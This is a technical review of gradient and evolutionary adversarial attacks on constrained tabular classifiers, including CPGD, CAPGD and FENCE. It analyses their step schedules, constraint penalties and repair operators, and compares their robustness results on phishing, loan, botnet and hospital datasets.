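| All 360 | 97.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| Packets-sent equation only | 97.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| Packets-received equation only | 97.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| 34 packet-size limits only | 75.3 | 95.3 | 31.4 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| All 324 inequalities only | 97.2 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
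| Half of the inequalities | 94.9 | 95.3 | 84.5 | 95.3 | 93.2 |
| A quarter of the inequalities | 93.4 | 95.3 | 59.9 | 95.3 | 37.8 |
| A tenth of the inequalities | 85.2 | 95.3 | 43.0 | 95.1 | 11.3 |

The figures for parts of the inequality group are averages over five random selections.

A single packet equation stops CAPGD completely on all five networks. With only one relation constraint, no two relation penalties can conflict, so conflict among the 360 terms cannot fully explain the failure. A more likely explanation is that the valid set is thin and the loss pulls examples away from it. CAPGD's repair does not help because the packet equations have a sum on each side, which leaves no single feature to recompute.

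The packet-size limits, which bound the ratio of bytes to packets, are the only non-linear rules in the botnet data. Surprisingly, CAPGD handles these rules best, but it fails to satisfy one linear equation. How much a rule lets the values vary seems to matter more than whether its formula is linear.

The inequalities fit the conflict explanation better. VIME's robust accuracy rises from 11.3% with a tenth of the inequalities to 93.2% with half. But it would also rise without any conflict, because a row must satisfy more rules at once. Measuring the angles between the penalty gradients during an attack would help separate the two effects.

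Simonetto also removed one group at a time, keeping the other three, but this did not help CAPGD on any network. We can learn little about the equations from these runs because each kept at least one packet equation.

### Rules with flat or misleading slopes

Some rules give the attack no useful direction even when the weight is right and nothing conflicts. In the Lending Club data a loan must run for either 36 or 60 months. The penalty for a term of T months is

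min( |T − 36|, |T − 60| )

The penalty is zero at the two legal values, 36 and 60 months, and rises to 12 at 48 months. Suppose a 36-month loan would fool the network if it ran for 60 months. A small step from 36 towards 60 raises the penalty, so a heavy penalty pushes the attack back to 36. A light one may let it stop at an illegal value such as 45. The gradient at 36 gives no information about the other legal value, but an evolutionary search can test 60 directly. The change may still exceed the attack's budget. If the scale runs from 36 months at 0 to 60 months at 1, the switch covers a distance of 1, twice the L2 budget in the 2024 tests.

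Features that must be whole numbers cause a related problem. If a count runs from 0 to 20, one unit is 0.05 on the scaled axis. CPGD's first step in the ten-round tests is also 0.05 long, but it is spread across all the features, and later steps are much shorter. CPGD rounds counts towards their original values. If it does so in every round, a count returns to its starting value unless almost the whole first step goes into that feature.

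A gradient step on a one-hot encoded category might change the 1 to 0.9 and one of the zeros to 0.1. Setting the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0 makes the encoding valid again, but it also restores the original category. The engineered XOR columns, which blocked CPGD but not MOEVA on the loan data, are an extreme case of the same problem.

### Gradient failure and robustness on the botnet data

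All five botnet networks in the 2024 tests would look robust if they were tested only with gradient attacks, because neither CPGD nor CAPGD lowered any network's accuracy by even 0.1 percentage points. Simonetto and colleagues also varied the number of CAPGD rounds from 5 to 100 when running it before the evolutionary search, and the botnet results did not change.

However, the evolutionary search alone reduced TabNet's robust accuracy to 0% in its standard run, and a run ten times as long reduced RLN's and VIME's to nearly 0%. So for at least three of the five networks, valid rows that fool the network exist within the budget, and the gradient attacks missed them.

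In the group-by-group test, VIME's robust accuracy fell from 95.1% to 0% when CAPGD had to obey only the packet-size limits. The resulting rows could violate the other 326 constraints, so they are useless to a real attacker. But they show that those constraints were protecting VIME from CAPGD, and that it is easy to fool without them.

STG, by contrast, stayed at 95.3% under every selection of constraints, and the longer evolutionary search did not lower that figure either. Its gates may have switched off the features that an attacker can change, leaving the network to rely mainly on the immutable ones, which would be real robustness. Alternatively, STG's output may be too flat around these rows to guide either attack. Inspecting which gates remain open would directly test the first explanation.

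### Adjusting the weights during the attack

The simplest fix for a penalty weight that is too small is to raise it. An attack could run with a weight of one, measure which rules the result breaks, multiply their weights by ten and continue. The exact-penalty theorem supports this, because the weight will eventually exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier. But a very heavy penalty creates a steep ridge along the constraint. The attack then jumps back and forth across the ridge and makes little progress along it towards rows that fool the network.

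Augmented Lagrangian methods try to avoid extreme weights by estimating the multipliers. They build on a squared penalty, which is smoother than the absolute value. In the one-feature example, this gives

a·x − (μ/2)(x − c)²

which is highest at x = c + a/μ. With a = 3, the violation is 3 for a weight of 1, 0.3 for a weight of 10 and 0.03 for a weight of 100. It never reaches zero. The augmented version adds a term with an estimated multiplier λ:

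a·x − λ(x − c) − (μ/2)(x − c)²

The highest point is now x = c + (a − λ)/μ. The method starts with λ = 0, and in each round it finds the best x and then adds μ(x − c) to λ. With a = 3 and μ = 10, the first round ends 0.3 above c. The update raises λ to 10 × 0.3 = 3, and the second round ends exactly at c, without any increase in μ. With a curved loss, the method needs more rounds. For an inequality, it also keeps λ from going below zero, so a rule that holds with room to spare ends up having no effect on x.

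Giving each constraint its own multiplier, in its own units, would deal with the weights and many of the differences in units. It would not help an attack cross from a 36-month loan to a 60-month one, and equality constraints would still need a tolerance or a final repair. Opposing penalties might be less of a problem, because the original row satisfies every constraint, which shows that they are compatible, and separate multipliers could achieve a balance that equal weights miss. The method is therefore worth trying, but success is not guaranteed because the theory describes local solutions of smooth problems.

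Neither CPGD nor CAPGD updates its weights in this way. Adding multipliers to them should be fairly easy, since the updates use the separate loss for each constraint, and TabularBench's *Attacks* page directs developers of new attacks to a component that returns it.

MOEVA instead scores misclassification, distance and total constraint violation separately, so it needs no weight to balance the loss against the penalties. However, it still adds the individual violations together, so a constraint measured in large units can dominate the total.

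A gradient attack can also alternate between the two goals. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) introduced CARDIFF, which takes several ordinary PGD steps to fool the network, then several steps that move the row back towards validity, and repeats the cycle. On the Lending Club data, the sum of squared violations across six relation constraints was 29.9 for PGD, 14.3 for CPGD and 1.8 for CARDIFF. CAPGD, whose objective also contains penalties, scored 157.8, more than five times as much as PGD, which has none.

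These scores measure the size of the violations, not the share of valid rows. If the instalment rule is in dollars, an error of $12.56 in that rule alone would produce CAPGD's score. CARDIFF's 1.8 is much lower but above zero, so some of its rows would fail a strict check.

Congrads, a software toolbox for training neural networks under constraints, changes the ordinary training step only when a constraint is violated. It adjusts a network's weights rather than the rows of a table, but an attack could use the same rule. The attack would follow the loss while the row is valid and correct the row as soon as it becomes invalid.

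## CAPGD: adaptive step sizes, momentum and two starting points

Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), the 2024 successor to CPGD, maximises the same objective, the network's loss minus the constraint penalties, but moves differently. Simonetto and colleagues suspected four faults in CPGD: its step length follows a fixed schedule, it does not react when progress stalls, it does not check constraints between rounds, and it starts only from the original row. To address the first two, they borrowed from Auto-PGD, a method from image research.

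In the main test, CAPGD cut the robust accuracy of one phishing detector to 10.9%, while CPGD left it at 91.9%. Most of that gap is probably due to poorly chosen settings for CPGD. CAPGD's average advantage over an earlier version of CPGD is about 10 percentage points.

### Auto-PGD

PGD needs a step size, and a poor choice can make a weak network look robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) adds that PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations, so further iterations bring little, and that PGD runs the same way whether or not it is still making progress.

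In Auto-PGD, the user chooses only the number of rounds. The attack begins with long steps that explore the whole ball around the original input, and it explores for longer when the run has more rounds. Whenever progress slows, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far, because short steps are most useful near a good candidate.

Croce and Hein compared PGD with Auto-PGD on four robust image networks, using 1,000 test images for each. They ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven step sizes, and Auto-PGD with limits between 25 and 1,000 iterations. Auto-PGD reached the highest loss in every case. They then attacked 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, and Auto-PGD did better than the best of six PGD versions on 32 of them.

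On images, Auto-PGD, which uses adaptive steps, left an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the PGD version that most often performed best. This gain of less than one point over a reasonably tuned PGD makes an 81-point gain on tabular data look suspicious.

### One round of CAPGD

A 2024 workshop paper, *Towards Adaptive Attacks on Constrained Tabular Machine Learning*, presented CAPGD as the first efficient gradient attack on tabular networks under constraints. Write L′ for the penalised objective, η for the step length and Π for the projection onto the budget. The attack starts at a row x₀ and takes one plain gradient step to x₁. Each later round goes as follows:

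1. Take a gradient step and project it: z = Π(xₖ + η∇L′(xₖ)).
2. Mix in the previous move: xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α(z − xₖ) + (1 − α)(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)), with α = 0.75.
3. Repair the row by recomputing features that must equal an expression.
4. If L′ is higher at the new row than at any earlier one, store the row.
5. If the round is a checkpoint, decide whether to halve η.

After the last round, the attack returns the stored row.

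The second step applies momentum. Suppose a feature has moved from 0.30 to 0.40 and the gradient step proposes 0.60. The new value is 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.575. If the gradient step proposes 0.20 instead, the feature only falls to 0.275, because a quarter of the previous upward move is still added.

This slightly reduces the zigzag that fixed steps produce around an equation. In the earlier example of a feature that must equal 1/3, each reversal now partly cancels the move before it. The jumps settle at 0.06 instead of 0.10, but the feature still never equals 1/3.

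The preprint by Simonetto and colleagues and Simonetto's thesis both misprint the last term of the momentum formula as xₖ − xₖ₊₁, which would define the new row partly in terms of itself. The final paper has xₖ − xₖ₋₁, which matches Auto-PGD.

### How the step shrinks

CAPGD starts with a step size of η = 2ε, twice the budget. If the attack scales the gradient to length 1, as CPGD does with the L2 norm, a first step from the original row always lands outside the ball, and the projection brings it back to the surface. The attack therefore uses its whole budget in the first step and searches for a better point in later rounds.

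The toy phishing detector from the start of the report gives the phishing row (0.50, 0.20) a probability of 0.65, and the attack budget is 0.15. One CAPGD step moves the row to (0.366, 0.267), where the probability is 0.48 and the detector misses the page. CPGD's ten-round schedule can move the row by at most a ninth of the budget in total, or 0.017. That lowers the probability only to 0.63, so the detector still flags the page. The toy example has no relation constraints, so the difference comes entirely from step length.

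CAPGD takes its checkpoints from Auto-PGD. They fall at set fractions p of the run, rounded up to whole rounds. The first fraction is 0.22, and each gap is 0.03 shorter than the one before it, down to a minimum of 0.06:

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06), with p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22

This gives the fractions 0.22, 0.41, 0.57, 0.70, 0.80, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.99. In a run of ten rounds, the checkpoints are at 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The last two fractions both round up to 10, the end of the run. The attack tests for a checkpoint after computing the next row, so a step-size cut at checkpoint 3 first affects the fifth update.

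With ε = 0.5, the step lengths are as follows if CAPGD halves the step at every checkpoint.

| Update | CAPGD | CPGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.000005 |
| 6 | 0.5 | below 0.000001 |
| 7 | 0.25 | below 0.000001 |
| 8 | 0.125 | below 0.000001 |
| 9 | 0.0625 | below 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.03125 | below 0.000001 |

Even on this fastest possible schedule, CAPGD's steps add up to about 5.5, compared with less than 0.06 for CPGD. CAPGD's last step is more than half as long as CPGD's first.

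### When the attack halves its step

At each checkpoint, CAPGD applies a progress test and a stall test, and halves the step if either one calls for it.

Under the progress test, the attack halves the step size if fewer than a fraction ρ = 0.75 of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the objective. Simonetto and colleagues write that the condition for halving holds if the loss rose in at least a fraction ρ of the steps, but the formula beside that sentence requires fewer. The formula must be right, since Croce and Hein keep the step size when at least that fraction of updates succeeds. Anyone who programmed the attack from the sentence would halve the step size when it was working well. The final paper corrects the momentum formula but repeats this error.

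The stall test halves the step size if it did not change at the last checkpoint and the best objective value has not improved since. This catches attacks that cycle without improving. For example, an attack that repeatedly raises the objective three times and then drops back to its starting value succeeds in exactly 75% of its updates, so the progress test alone would never reduce its step size.

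With ten rounds, the progress test is much stricter than "75%" suggests. The first checkpoint covers three updates, and 75% of three is 2.25, so all three must succeed. The second covers two updates, which must both succeed, and every later checkpoint covers one. A single failed update therefore always shortens the step at the next checkpoint. In a run of 100 rounds, the first checkpoint covers 22 updates, and the test allows up to five failures.

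Croce and Hein tested their schedule on images with at least 25 rounds, and CAPGD uses the same constants on tabular data with ten rounds. Simonetto and colleagues call CAPGD parameter-free because the user chooses only the number of rounds. This is convenient, but it doesn't show that the constants suit tabular data, and their paper reports no test of other values for α, ρ or the checkpoints.

### The row that the attack returns

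CAPGD stores the row with the highest penalised objective, and that row need not be valid. Suppose the attack passes through two rows:

- One satisfies every constraint, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4. The loss is 0.92 and the penalty is zero, so the objective is 0.92.
- The other breaks a constraint, with a penalty of 0.3, and the correct class gets a probability of 0.2. The loss is 1.61, so the objective is 1.31.

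The pseudocode keeps the invalid row. The evaluation then rejects it and counts the network's answer as correct, although the attack had already found a valid row that fools the network.

The released code reduces this problem but may not remove it. TabularBench's reference for the attack lists a final repair of the equations, which is on by default, but no option for preferring valid rows. TabularBench's guide for developers of new attacks refers them to a separate component that measures success under the constraints. An attack could call such a check in every round and keep any row that passes. This could lower the measured robust accuracy but not raise it, and would add one check per round.

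The pseudocode also omits Auto-PGD's return to the best point found so far each time it cuts the step size. Without that return, the short final steps refine the current row, even if an earlier one was better. The documentation lists a "best restart" switch, on by default, which may restore this behavior.

### Two starting points

CAPGD runs once from the original row and once from a random point in the ball around it. The original row is valid, but the gradient there gives only one first step, which may end in a region where the attack finds only invalid rows. Simonetto and colleagues added the random start to reduce this risk.

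A random starting point has the opposite weakness because it usually breaks several constraints, so the penalties affect the direction from the first step. Repair can restore the equations that define a single feature, but the gradient has to fix the other violations.

Cross-entropy loss makes this harder because its slope is weakest at the start of an attack and grows as the attack succeeds. If a network gives a phishing address a 0.999 probability of being phishing, the slope of the loss is a thousandth of the slope of the underlying score difference. The attack adds the loss and the penalties before scaling the gradient, so any broken constraint then determines almost the whole direction of the step.

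Croce and Hein showed that vanishing gradients can make a network look more robust than it is. On one image network, nearly every entry of the gradient came out as exactly zero, so PGD had little effect. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which does not change its decisions, made the same attack much more effective.

They proposed a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which compares the scores directly:

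−(z_y − the highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class. This loss needs at least three classes, and the tabular data sets in these tests have two. The older Carlini–Wagner loss uses only the numerator and works with two classes. On the 43 image networks, switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to this loss lowered average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 49.46%, a much larger drop than the adaptive steps had brought. The released CAPGD offers cross-entropy, its default, and the loss that needs at least three classes. A version with the plain score difference would be an obvious thing to try.

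### Results on four data sets

Simonetto and colleagues compared CAPGD with CPGD and LowProFool on five network designs and four data sets, with an L2 budget of 0.5. LowProFool is an earlier gradient attack on tabular models that balances fooling the network against keeping changes hard to notice, and it ignores relation constraints. LowProFool ran for 20,000 rounds, while the other two attacks ran for ten each.

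LowProFool lowered the accuracy of only one of the 20 networks, by 0.3 points. On the botnet data, where two packet equations block gradient attacks, none of the three attacks had any effect. The table gives the other results as accuracy in percent and includes a version of CAPGD without adaptive steps.

| Data set | Network | Clean | CPGD | CAPGD without adaptive steps | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
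| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 34.6 | 10.9 |
| URL | RLN | 94.4 | 92.8 | 30.2 | 12.6 |
| URL | VIME | 92.5 | 90.7 | 65.2 | 56.3 |
| URL | STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 75.3 | 72.6 |
| URL | TabNet | 93.4 | 88.5 | 34.4 | 19.3 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 44.4 | 27.1 |
| LCLD | RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| LCLD | VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| LCLD | STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 59.7 | 55.5 |
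| LCLD | TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| WiDS | TabTransformer | 75.5 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 48.0 |
| WiDS | RLN | 77.5 | 77.3 | 72.3 | 61.8 |
| WiDS | VIME | 72.3 | 71.5 | 62.9 | 51.4 |
| WiDS | STG | 77.6 | 77.5 | 74.0 | 65.1 |
| WiDS | TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 42.3 | 10.2 |

CAPGD beats CPGD on every network in the table. On the loan data, CPGD doesn't lower the accuracy of any of the five networks, but CAPGD lowers the accuracy of three to below 7%, which shows that those three were not robust within this budget.

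STG held up best on the phishing and loan data, keeping 72.6% and 55.5%. As with its botnet results, this could mean that the model is robust or that the attack failed.

The researchers also counted the rows each attack broke across all data sets and networks, combining five runs with different random seeds. CAPGD broke all 132 rows that CPGD broke, all 3 that LowProFool broke, and 6,597 that neither did. They conclude that CAPGD makes other gradient attacks redundant. The counts support this for the two attacks as tested, but CAPGD only had to match them on 135 easy rows, and a stronger CPGD might have broken rows that CAPGD misses.

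### Which parts of CAPGD matter

CAPGD differs from CPGD in several ways, so Simonetto and colleagues removed its parts one at a time. The effects of removing each part except the repair step, across the 15 networks in the table above, are as follows.

| Part removed | Average rise in robust accuracy (points) | Largest rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive steps | 11.5 | 32.1 (WiDS, TabNet) |
| Start from the original row | 6.0 | 26.8 (LCLD, TabNet) |
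| Start from a random point | 3.8 | 10.9 (LCLD, TabTransformer) |

Adaptive steps matter most, especially on the hospital data. Removing them raises TabNet's robust accuracy there from 10.2% to 42.3%. On the loan data, RLN, VIME and TabNet lose nearly all their accuracy with or without adaptive steps.

But the version without adaptive steps is still far stronger than CPGD. Averaged over the 15 networks, CAPGD's figures are 44.9 points lower than CPGD's, and this version's are 33.4 points lower. So about three quarters of the improvement does not depend on adaptation. The share is 90% on the loan data, 76% on the phishing data and 43% on the hospital data.

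The weaker version, which does not adapt its step size, probably keeps a long step throughout, though the paper does not specify this. If it used CPGD's schedule, it would barely move from either starting point and could hardly have cut TabTransformer's robust accuracy on the phishing data from 91.9% to 34.6%. Step length is therefore the most likely source of most of the gain, with the second start and, on the loan data, repair contributing the rest.

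The results for the two starts are harder to interpret, because removing one also halves the number of attempts. Over five runs, the attack without the original start broke 98% of the rows that it or the full CAPGD could break, but the attack without the random start broke only 87%.

This reverses the order in the table because a run from the original row gives the same result every time, so repeating it five times adds nothing, while five random starts are five different attempts. With enough random starts, also starting from the original row adds little. TabularBench's version of CAPGD uses one random restart by default. Raising that number seems like an easy way to strengthen the attack on any network that appears robust.

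Simonetto and colleagues write that all components of CAPGD contribute to its success, but they never tested the attack with only momentum removed.

### How much of the gain is left

The comparison put CPGD at a disadvantage by running it for only ten rounds, in which it barely changes the input. With the 1,000 rounds used in the 2022 experiments, its first 142 steps alone could cover 14 times the perturbation budget.

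The 2022 attack succeeded on about a tenth of the loans with a perturbation budget of 0.2, while the 2024 attack succeeded on none with a budget of 0.5. The two figures are not directly comparable because the networks were different, but the larger budget should have made the attack easier.

CAPGD also computed about 20 gradients per row, from two starts of ten rounds each, while CPGD computed ten. Extra rounds alone would not have raised CPGD's success rate to CAPGD's, since doubling its rounds from 1,000 to 2,000 in 2022 added less than one point. A second start might have helped CPGD more.

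The 2023 version of CPGD, which probably took longer steps, is a better baseline for CAPGD than the 2024 version. On the six phishing and loan networks with results for both versions, robust accuracy under CAPGD averages 62 points lower than under the 2024 CPGD, but only 10 points lower than under the 2023 version.

The remaining gain is uneven. Against TabTransformer on the loan data, the 2023 CPGD left 58.4% accuracy and CAPGD left 27.1%. Against VIME on the phishing data, CPGD was slightly stronger, leaving 54.7% accuracy compared with 56.3% for CAPGD. The loan networks in the two papers have clean accuracies up to 1.1 points apart, so small differences on the loan data are not meaningful.

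An advantage of about 10 points is close to the 11.5 points that adaptive steps contribute in the ablation. The two estimates come from different comparisons, and both suggest that adaptation helps moderately. The headline figure of 81 points instead measures how badly a fixed schedule can fail when someone changes the number of rounds.

That failure is a good argument for CAPGD. CAPGD scales its checkpoint spacing to the length of the run, and its first step always matches the budget, so a user is much less likely to end up with an attack that stalls. To measure the gain properly, researchers would need to give CPGD both starting points, as many gradients as CAPGD and a choice of several step lengths, then compare CAPGD with CPGD's best result on each network.

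## Repairing dependent features during the attack: FENCE and CAPGD

Penalties push a row towards satisfying an equation but rarely make it hold exactly. Repair is more direct, because the attack changes some features and then recalculates those that depend on them. For example, an attack on a credit model can choose the amount, rate and term of a loan and then calculate the instalment from them.

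Two gradient attacks repair dependent features while they run. FENCE (2019) updates whole groups of related columns, using rules written by hand for each application. CAPGD handles only equations that define a single feature, but it takes them directly from the constraint set, so it needs no extra code for a new data set.

### How FENCE updates a family of features

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, designed their attack for network security, where many columns are statistics computed from logs. A botnet operator cannot edit the column for the most bytes sent in one connection. The operator can only send more traffic, which may change the minimum, maximum and total together. FENCE therefore sorts such columns into families and gives each family a representative feature that determines how the others change. One round goes as follows:

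1. Compute the gradient for every feature that the attacker can change, and pick the feature with the largest gradient.
2. If that feature belongs to no family, move it alone and project the row onto the budget.
3. If it belongs to a family, move the family's representative along its own gradient and update all the dependent features.
4. If the row is now too far from the original, undo the change, halve the step and update the family again. Repeat until the row is within the budget.

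The attack stops when the network misclassifies the row or the rounds run out. The text describes the undoing in step 4, but the pseudocode omits it, so code that follows the pseudocode literally would move the row further away with each attempt.

The update in step 3 depends on the type of relation. If a feature must stay within a range, or within a certain ratio to another feature, FENCE clips it to the nearest allowed value. For an equation such as xᵢ = xⱼ/xₖ, FENCE changes xⱼ, holds xₖ fixed and recalculates xᵢ. For statistics, it divides the new total by the new count to get the average, and updates the minimum or maximum if the added traffic contains a more extreme value.

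In the botnet data (CTU-13), each of 17 ports has its own family of features. The attack adds a fixed number of connections on the chosen port and uses the gradient to set how many packets they carry. It then keeps the bytes and duration within realistic ratios to the packets. It never removes traffic, so it doesn't disrupt the botnet's existing activity.

### FENCE's results on botnet traffic

Chernikova and Oprea attacked 397 botnet rows that their neural network had detected. The attack succeeded on 99% of them at an L2 distance of 16. One altered row, at distance 14, required only 12 extra connections on port 443. The log entry for such a connection shows 87 packets of 1,292 bytes each, a packet size below the 1,500-byte limit.

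The attack needed a large budget. At distance 8, the network still ranked a botnet row above a normal one 93% of the time, compared with 98% before the attack. At distance 12, it did so only 12% of the time.

These results complicate the conclusion of Simonetto and colleagues that gradient attacks are ineffective on the botnet data. They left FENCE, which is also a gradient attack, out of their comparison. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Chernikova and Oprea used a different network, much larger distances and their own list of dependencies instead of the 360 constraints.

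Still, updating families suits the two packet equations that stop CAPGD, because an update can add every new packet to both totals, which keeps them equal. CAPGD's failure on the botnet data may therefore come from how it handles constraints rather than its use of gradients.

### Repair during the attack or afterwards

A second experiment compared repair during the attack with repair at the end. It used a company's private data on web domains, which had 89 features. The attacker could change 31 of them. Chernikova and Oprea attacked 412 malicious domains that their network had classified correctly.

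They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, an image attack that minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty for failing to fool the network. It fooled the network on 98% of the domains, but it produced impossible rows. In one, a single computer made all 233.56 connections to a domain, yet the average per computer was 59.94.

| Attack | Success rate at L2 distance 20 (%) |
|---|---|
| FENCE | 98.3 |
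| FENCE, with features chosen at random | 91.7 |
| FENCE, with features and step sizes chosen at random | 57 |
| FENCE, with the Carlini–Wagner objective | 79 |
| Carlini–Wagner, repaired at the end | 0.5 |

The last attack kept the value of each family's representative and recalculated the other features once, after the attack finished. Only 2 of the 412 rows still fooled the network, which the paper prints as 0.005%. The solver that Simonetto and colleagues applied to PGD's output failed similarly because it also corrected rows regardless of the network's prediction. FENCE recalculates the family before it computes the next gradient, so later steps can recover progress that a repair undoes.

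The 91.7% for randomly chosen features suggests that the budget was generous. One altered domain, at a distance of only 10, supports this. Its received bytes rose from 32.32 to 43,653.50 and its sent bytes from 2.0 to 2,702.62, which kept their ratio at 16.15 as the rules require. Its registration age rose from 349 to 3,616. If that feature counts days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge the cost and suggest making the feature immutable if it is too high. FENCE's design guarantees that rows are feasible only under the rules it is given.

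They also trained a network on examples generated by FENCE, which cut the attack's success rate at distance 20 to 16.5%. The test included no other attacks, so the network may have learned to resist only FENCE's particular way of changing rows.

The main drawback of FENCE is that someone has to define the families, their representatives and the update function for each application. Simonetto and colleagues consider its code too closely tied to botnet data for use elsewhere. Chernikova and Oprea call the update rules reusable, and some are, such as the rule for ratios, but a bank would still have to define its own families.

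### CAPGD's repair operator

CAPGD avoids that work by repairing less. If an equation with a single feature on its left-hand side does not hold, the operator sets that feature to the value of the right-hand side. In the earlier loan example, it resets the instalment to $298.93. In an example from TabularBench's documentation, the first of three features must equal the sum of the other two, so the repair changes the row (0, 1, 2) to (3, 1, 2).

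The operator may leave other relation constraints broken, as the final version of the CAPGD paper acknowledges. The preprint by Simonetto and colleagues overstated the operator's effect by saying that it projects each row back into the valid data space, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), which uses CAPGD, repeats that description.

Repair does not search for the nearest valid row, so it is not strictly a projection either. If x₁ must equal x₂, for example, repair turns (0.2, 0.8) into (0.8, 0.8), a move of 0.6, although (0.5, 0.5) is only 0.42 away.

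The operator cannot repair violated inequalities because they do not determine a value. If a borrower has 12 open accounts but only 10 in total, the attack could lower the first number, raise the second or do both. If-then rules leave the same kind of choice. An address that contains "http" but no slash becomes valid if the attack adds a slash or removes the "http". CAPGD leaves all these cases to the penalties. Handling them together with the equations requires a search, such as the one *CaFA* (2025) runs with a solver.

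A single pass of repairs can fail when definitions are circular, even if every rule is an equation. Take the rules x₁ = x₂ + 0.1 and x₂ = x₁/2, and the row (0.6, 0.4). The operator sets x₁ to 0.5 and then x₂ to 0.25, but now x₁ should be 0.35. Repeated passes would approach the solution (0.2, 0.1). If the second rule were x₂ = 2x₁, each pass would move the row further from a solution. If the definitions contain no loop, the operator only has to repair each feature after the ones it depends on.

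An equation may also define a feature that the attacker cannot change. If the lender fixed the instalment, CAPGD could not overwrite it, and the equation would stay broken. The attack could instead solve the equation for the loan amount:

L = I · ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1) / (R(1 + R)ᵀ)

No general formula of this kind exists for the interest rate, so repairing the rate would require a numerical search. The operator could also handle the botnet's packet equations if they were rearranged to express one column in terms of the other 89. That column would then have to offset the combined error of all the others, which could easily push it outside its bounds or violate one of the inequalities.

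### Clipping before or after the repair

The 2022 version of CPGD repairs a row and then clips it to the budget. CAPGD clips first and then repairs, but either order can fail.

Suppose the rule is x₂ = x₁², the original row is (0.5, 0.25) and the L2 budget is 0.5. A gradient step then raises x₁ to 0.9 and leaves x₂ unchanged.

- CPGD repairs the row to (0.9, 0.81), which is 0.69 from the original. Clipping shortens the change to 0.5 and gives (0.791, 0.657). The rule requires x₂ to be 0.625, so the equation no longer holds.
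- CAPGD starts with (0.9, 0.25), which is only 0.4 from the original, so clipping has no effect. The repair then gives (0.9, 0.81), which obeys the rule but lies outside the budget.

Both attacks fail on this row, but FENCE's approach would succeed. After finding that a change of 0.4 in x₁ is too large, it would try 0.2 and get (0.7, 0.49), which satisfies the rule and is 0.31 from the original. A later round could use the rest of the budget.

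CPGD's order preserves linear equations under the L2 norm. Clipping moves the row in a straight line towards the original, so a linear equation that holds for both rows also holds for the clipped row. Under the L-infinity norm, clipping can break a linear equation because it shortens some changes and not others. For example, with the rule x₂ = 2x₁, an original row of (0.2, 0.4) and a budget of 0.1, clipping turns the valid row (0.28, 0.56) into (0.28, 0.50). The instalment equation is non-linear, so clipping can break it under either norm.

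In CAPGD, the next round's projection usually brings the row back inside the budget, but the repair that follows can push it out again. The pseudocode also stores the best row immediately after the repair, without checking its distance. Since a longer move often produces a higher loss, this can favour rows outside the budget, which the evaluation then counts as failures. In the example, clipping and repairing once more, with no gradient step, gives (0.791, 0.625), which is valid and 0.47 from the original. A few such passes at the end would add little computation to the attack, although they will not always reach a valid row.

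### Gradients that ignore the repair

The gradient treats every feature as independent, but the repair recomputes some features from others. A step that would raise the model's loss without the repair can therefore lower it after the repair.

Suppose the loss that the attacker wants to raise goes up by 0.02 for each extra $1,000 of loan when the instalment stays the same, and goes down by 0.001 for each extra dollar of instalment. The gradient step therefore raises the loan amount and lowers the instalment, but the repair then overwrites the instalment. On the terms of the earlier example, an extra $1,000 of loan adds $33.21 to the instalment, so the loss changes by 0.02 − 0.033 = −0.013, and the attacker would have needed to reduce the loan amount to raise the loss.

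CAPGD measures its progress after the repair, so it would count this step as a failure and might halve the step length. But a shorter step in the wrong direction still lowers the loss. The penalty does not correct the direction either, because the violation is zero after a repair. FENCE can also step in the wrong direction, since it moves the representative feature along that feature's own gradient without accounting for the effect on the rest of the family.

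Differentiating through the repair would correct the direction. If a rule sets feature x_d to g(x), the chain rule gives the true slope for each free feature xᵢ:

∂L/∂xᵢ + (∂L/∂x_d) · (∂g/∂xᵢ)

In the loan example, this is the −0.013 per $1,000 calculated above. The attack would search over only the free features and compute the others from them, so these equations would need no penalty. It would still have to measure the distance after the repair and handle inequalities separately. The correction also depends on g having a useful slope. For the engineered XOR columns, the repair would produce the right value, but the slope of g is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient would not account for the jump.

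### What the repair contributes

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAPGD with the repair step removed from each round. On the phishing and hospital data (URL and WiDS), this changed robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points for any network. On the botnet data, CAPGD failed with or without the repair. The repair had a clear effect only on the loan data (LCLD), shown here as robust accuracy in percent.

| Loan network | With repair in every round | Without |
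|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 27.1 | 38.3 |
| RLN | 0.2 | 5.3 |
| VIME | 2.6 | 17.9 |
| STG | 55.5 | 59.4 |
| TabNet | 6.3 | 30.4 |

The average rise is 11.9 points, compared with 4.9 points on the same data when CAPGD runs without its adaptive steps. On the loan data, removing repair had a larger effect than removing any other part tested.

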